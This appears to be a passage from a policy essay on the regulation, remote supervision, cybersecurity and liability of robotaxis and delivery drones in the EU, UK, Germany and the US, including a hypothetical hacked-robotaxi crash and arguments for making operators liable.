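Both regulations bind the manufacturer, which might not be the company that runs the robotaxi service and its remote centre. In April 2026, a UN working group discussed changes to Regulation 155 for remote operation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

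The United States applies neither regulation and has no general federal cybersecurity standard for cars. NHTSA publishes voluntary guidance and can act on a dangerous flaw after it is discovered, as it did with the Jeep. California asks companies to certify that their driverless cars meet industry standards for resisting attacks and false control commands.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

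In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected them to take effect in about a month, but the formal process is slower. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the regulation, so it was still a draft in early December. It becomes law only if no more than a fifth of those countries object. A parallel text under another treaty covers countries such as the United States, which would have to write it into their own law before it bound any company.

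Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system and a data recorder in each vehicle. They would also have to monitor their cars in service and show that the software drives at least as well as a competent human. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these methods than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This makes sense because the software meets countless situations and a company could tune its cars to pass a fixed set of tests. But the result depends on how skilled and sceptical the auditors are. Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology, in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

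The text gives little detail about human supervisors. It mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The proposal calls for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without them, two companies could describe the same job differently and argue that different duties apply.

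Negotiators are also still settling which attacks companies must report. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require companies to report any threat to a safety-relevant control unit, not only successful attacks. It would also remove manipulation of the driving system's control channel as a separate item. That could be a mistake, because false advice from a genuine remote centre can cause a crash without compromising any unit in the car.

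### Rules for remote staff

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) bars a remote supervisor, which it calls a "remote intervention operator", from driving the vehicle. The operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the software proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator can ask the software to move the vehicle to a better place at up to 6 km/h (3.7 mph). Tesla's remote driving at up to 10 mph would break these rules. Waymo's 2 mph tool would meet the speed limit, but the company would have to show that the car's software was still driving. The Commission has since amended the regulation, so companies need to check the consolidated version of March 2026.

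Germany has focused on qualifications. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for each vehicle, and the detailed rules require that person to have technical training, such as an engineering degree. Such training may help a supervisor diagnose a fault, but it doesn't guarantee that they will correctly interpret the lights on a school bus.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes companies responsible for driverless vehicles. A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. A separate company, usually the developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding it, is a crime, and prosecutors can charge the manager responsible for that information as well as the company. Much of the Act depends on further regulations. The government planned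 to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

California's 2018 testing rules required remote operators to hold the right class of driving licence. In April 2025, the state proposed separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. A state law in effect since July 2026 requires companies to staff an emergency telephone line at all times and, within two minutes of an official request, direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. The law addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power cut, but companies still have to check that each request is genuine.

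### Bans on Chinese and Russian suppliers

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department banned automated driving software and systems that connect cars to outside networks if they have certain links to China or Russia. The ban applies to software from the 2027 model year and to communications hardware from the 2030 model year. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, with some exceptions. Models it had already approved can stay on sale.

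Supporters of the ban can argue that a car could pass every inspection before sale and still receive a malicious update two years later, if a government ordered the supplier to send one. The ban reduces that risk, but a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to the quality of its code. A ban on hostile suppliers would not have prevented the Jeep, Kia and Subaru flaws, which were ordinary engineering mistakes.

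### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

Some US safety standards assume that a vehicle has a human driver. One requires a foot control for the main brakes. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks afterwards if it has doubts, whereas European authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Zoox and Tesla have both built robotaxis without the usual controls but have dealt with the standards in opposite ways.

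In July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox's request for an exemption that lets it deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, The Straits Times reports in *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. The exemption waives requirements for manual brake controls, mirrors, windscreen wipers and sun visors, among other things, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026). In return, Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep all its remote operators in the United States. Levin explains in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that Zoox also needed two state permits to charge for rides in California.

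Tesla certified that its two-seat Cybercab meets every federal standard and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) puts the penalty for not answering properly at $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million. If Tesla answered none of the questions and each counted as a separate violation, the penalty would reach that limit in about 238 days.

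Tesla answered NHTSA by the 30 October deadline but asked it to keep the whole response confidential. NHTSA had asked whether Tesla fitted temporary driver controls for certification and then removed them, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which cites the website Electrek. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) notes that the public version of the answers contains no information. NHTSA had found no violation by early November. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies (reported in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*). Outsiders cannot test that view against Tesla's reasoning until NHTSA releases the response.

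The exemption gives NHTSA more control, because the agency can impose conditions and withdraw its permission. Critics worry about favouritism. Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) argues that NHTSA could base its future standards on Zoox's technology, since the agency promised oversight that would "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". NHTSA says the standards will be technology-neutral. The UN forum has avoided individual exemptions by rewriting existing rules for vehicles without driver controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations.

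Neither American case depends on whether an intruder could take over the car, because the federal standards do not address that risk. But the lack of manual controls still affects security. A police officer cannot get into a Cybercab and steer it away, as one did with a Waymo car in Austin. Tesla's guide for emergency workers, the only substantial document the company left public, describes a touchscreen they can use to move the car after a camera on the door pillar checks their identification. A thief whose forged badge passed that check could use the same screen.

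### The FAA's proposal for delivery drones

Part 108, the general US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, was still a proposal in early December 2026. The FAA published it jointly with the Transportation Security Administration in August 2025. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from then, until 7 December, to issue a final rule. Ryan reports that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July. Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, said officials had taken extra time to avoid tying the rule to one technology, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He expected the final version to be very close to what was already public.

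The proposal would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would oversee the company's flights as a whole, and flight coordinators would watch the aircraft and step in when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence, but the company would have to train both. It would also need cybersecurity policies to protect its networks, equipment and data from unauthorised access, and key staff would undergo security vetting. These are mainly process requirements, like those in UN Regulation 155. They would leave the company to decide, for example, whether a parcel latch needs signed commands.

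Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones would have priority over crewed aircraft in many places under the proposed rule, but not over those that broadcast their position electronically. This exception creates a security risk because the usual broadcast signal, ADS-B, carries no proof of who sent it. Someone with a transmitter could fake the signal of an approaching aeroplane and make a delivery drone give way. The drone should check the broadcast against its own sensors, though giving way unnecessarily may be safer than ignoring a real aeroplane.

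### European laws on aviation security, AI and connected products

Three other sets of European rules sound as if they should cover these machines, but their exemptions leave large gaps.

| EU law | Driverless cars | Delivery drones |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation information security rules | Not covered | Cover drone traffic services, but generally not delivery operators below the "certified" category |
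| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Only indirectly, through vehicle rules | Only indirectly, through aviation rules |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Excludes vehicles under the EU's vehicle safety regulation | Excludes certified aircraft, but probably covers many uncertified drones |

The aviation rules, known as Part-IS, have applied in full since February 2026. They require airlines, aircraft designers and other aviation organisations to manage information security risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Europe divides drone flights by risk into "open", "specific" and "certified" categories. Part-IS usually would not cover a company delivering parcels in the specific category, even if it covers the traffic service that guides the company's drones. An intruder would probably attack whichever of the two had weaker defences.

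Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, understand its limits and stop it. Article 15 requires protection against attacks, including inputs designed to fool a model, such as the altered traffic signs described earlier. Neither article applies directly to AI systems in cars or drones that fall under the EU's vehicle or aviation laws, but the Commission has to take these requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for those products. This is weaker than requiring the products to meet them, so the effect will depend on how the Commission rewrites texts such as its 2022 regulation on automated vehicles.

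The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from December 2027. A plug-in device that insurers use to record driving would probably come under the Act, even though the car it plugs into does not. That would partly address the security weakness such devices add to a car.

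### The moral crumple zone

Most of these rules concern what companies do before an accident. Afterwards, people look for someone to blame, and the supervisor who gave the last command is easy to identify. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how a person with little control over an automated system can be held responsible for its failure. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

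After the death in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The supervisor in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly at fault, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's constant attention, and she was the only party to receive a criminal sentence. Elish's idea applies whenever a person's share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control, even if that person was at fault.

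The remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus could face similar criticism. Whether that criticism would be fair depends on what the video showed, how long the agent had to answer and how many similar questions had come in that morning. The company holds most of that evidence.

### Who is responsible for a hacked robotaxi?

Suppose a robotaxi stops at a junction where the traffic lights have failed and sends a supervisor a request to cross. An attacker has used a flaw in the car's video software to replace the live picture with a recording of the same junction when it was empty. The supervisor studies the recording for eight seconds and approves the request. A parked van hides a cyclist from the car's own sensors, and the car hits the cyclist. The maker issued a fix for the flaw 30 days earlier, but the operator, a separate company, has not yet installed it.

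| Party | What it controlled | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The false video | None, but police may never find the attacker |
| Maker | The flaw, and a design that accepted unsigned video | It had issued a repair |
| Operator | When to install the repair, and whether one answer was enough to cross | It needed time to test the repair |
| Supervisor | One answer | The screen showed an empty junction |

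A simple way to judge the supervisor is to ask whether a careful colleague would have made the same decision. If 98 out of 100 trained colleagues would also have said "yes" to that picture, blaming the supervisor doesn't explain the accident, nor would replacing them prevent another. The supervisor would deserve more blame if the console had shown a warning that the picture was 40 seconds old. But if it had shown 200 false warnings of that kind during the same shift, much of the blame would fall on the company that left the console in that state.

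The injured cyclist's claim depends on where the crash happens. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it was not careless. Software counts as a product, and weak cybersecurity can make a product defective. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the cyclist because the attacker helped cause the crash. These rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so older law still applies to cars already on the road.

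In Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. That works well if a hacked car is still driving itself, but it is less clear what happens if an intruder steers the car directly. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle is travelling autonomously only when its equipment, not an individual, controls it. An insurer could argue that a car steered this way no longer qualifies, and the victim might have to claim as if a thief had been driving.

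Under German law, the keeper of a car is normally liable for the harm it does, without proof of fault. If somebody uses the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person becomes liable instead, but the keeper remains liable if their own carelessness made the use possible. If this rule were applied to hacking, an operator's liability would depend on whether it had left the flaw unpatched. An operator that had left a known flaw open for 30 days would have trouble denying that its carelessness contributed. In the United States, the result would depend mainly on each state's law of negligence and defective products.

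### The case for making the operator pay

One solution is to make the operator compensate every victim, even when it has taken reasonable care, and let it recover money from others afterwards. The cyclist could then sue one company without having to work out which piece of software failed. The operator also decides when to install updates, how many supervisors to employ and whether to suspend the service, so it can do more than a supervisor to prevent the next accident.

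Liability affects what a company is willing to spend. Suppose that a security measure costs $400,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $100 million attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents an average of

0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

of harm a year. An operator that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. If courts usually blamed the attacker, the maker or the supervisor, and the operator paid only 30 percent, the measure would save it just $300,000 a year and it would have no financial reason to buy it.

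Operator liability also gives companies less reason to blame supervisors. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work, but a company that hires remote staff through a contractor may argue that the contractor employs them. If the operator must pay no matter who was careless, that argument no longer helps it against the victim. Supervisors could still face criminal charges, so prosecutors would need the same evidence about the pictures supervisors saw, the time they had and their workload to decide whom to charge.

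Operators can choose what to buy and write contracts that make the maker reimburse them, even if they cannot repair the maker's code. A large fleet could insist on such terms, but a small shuttle company might have to accept whatever the maker offered. Zoox can hardly object that it cannot repair the code, because it builds its own vehicles and runs the service.

The operator earns money by putting remotely connected cars on public roads, and the cyclist never agreed to the risk. These are reasons to make the operator pay, though it may also seem unfair to charge a company for a crime against it. Courts do not usually make a shopkeeper compensate customers whom a robber injures. This objection is more persuasive when a foreign military carries out the attack, because perhaps no reasonable amount of security would have stopped it.

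Another objection is that higher costs could keep safer vehicles off the road. Waymo reports that its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, if liability costs kept its cars from driving 10 million miles and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. The figures are the company's own and include no large cyber attack, so they cannot show that lower liability would be worth the risk. They do suggest that, without a good reason, robotaxi operators should not face stricter rules than human drivers for ordinary accidents.

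Insurers are concerned that one attack can affect many cars at once. Suppose each injury crash costs $500,000. The 34 crashes expected from Waymo's fleet in a quarter would cost $17 million, while an attack that caused 300 such crashes in an afternoon would cost $150 million. An insurer can prepare for the steady losses, but it may refuse to cover the attack or charge more than a small operator can afford.

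Nuclear liability law is a possible model. Many countries make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident regardless of fault, but cap the amount and require insurance up to the cap. A similar rule for robotaxis would give victims a reliable source of payment and make the risk insurable. Victims would bear any loss above the cap unless the government paid. Because the operator would not bear that loss, a low cap would weaken its reason to invest in security.
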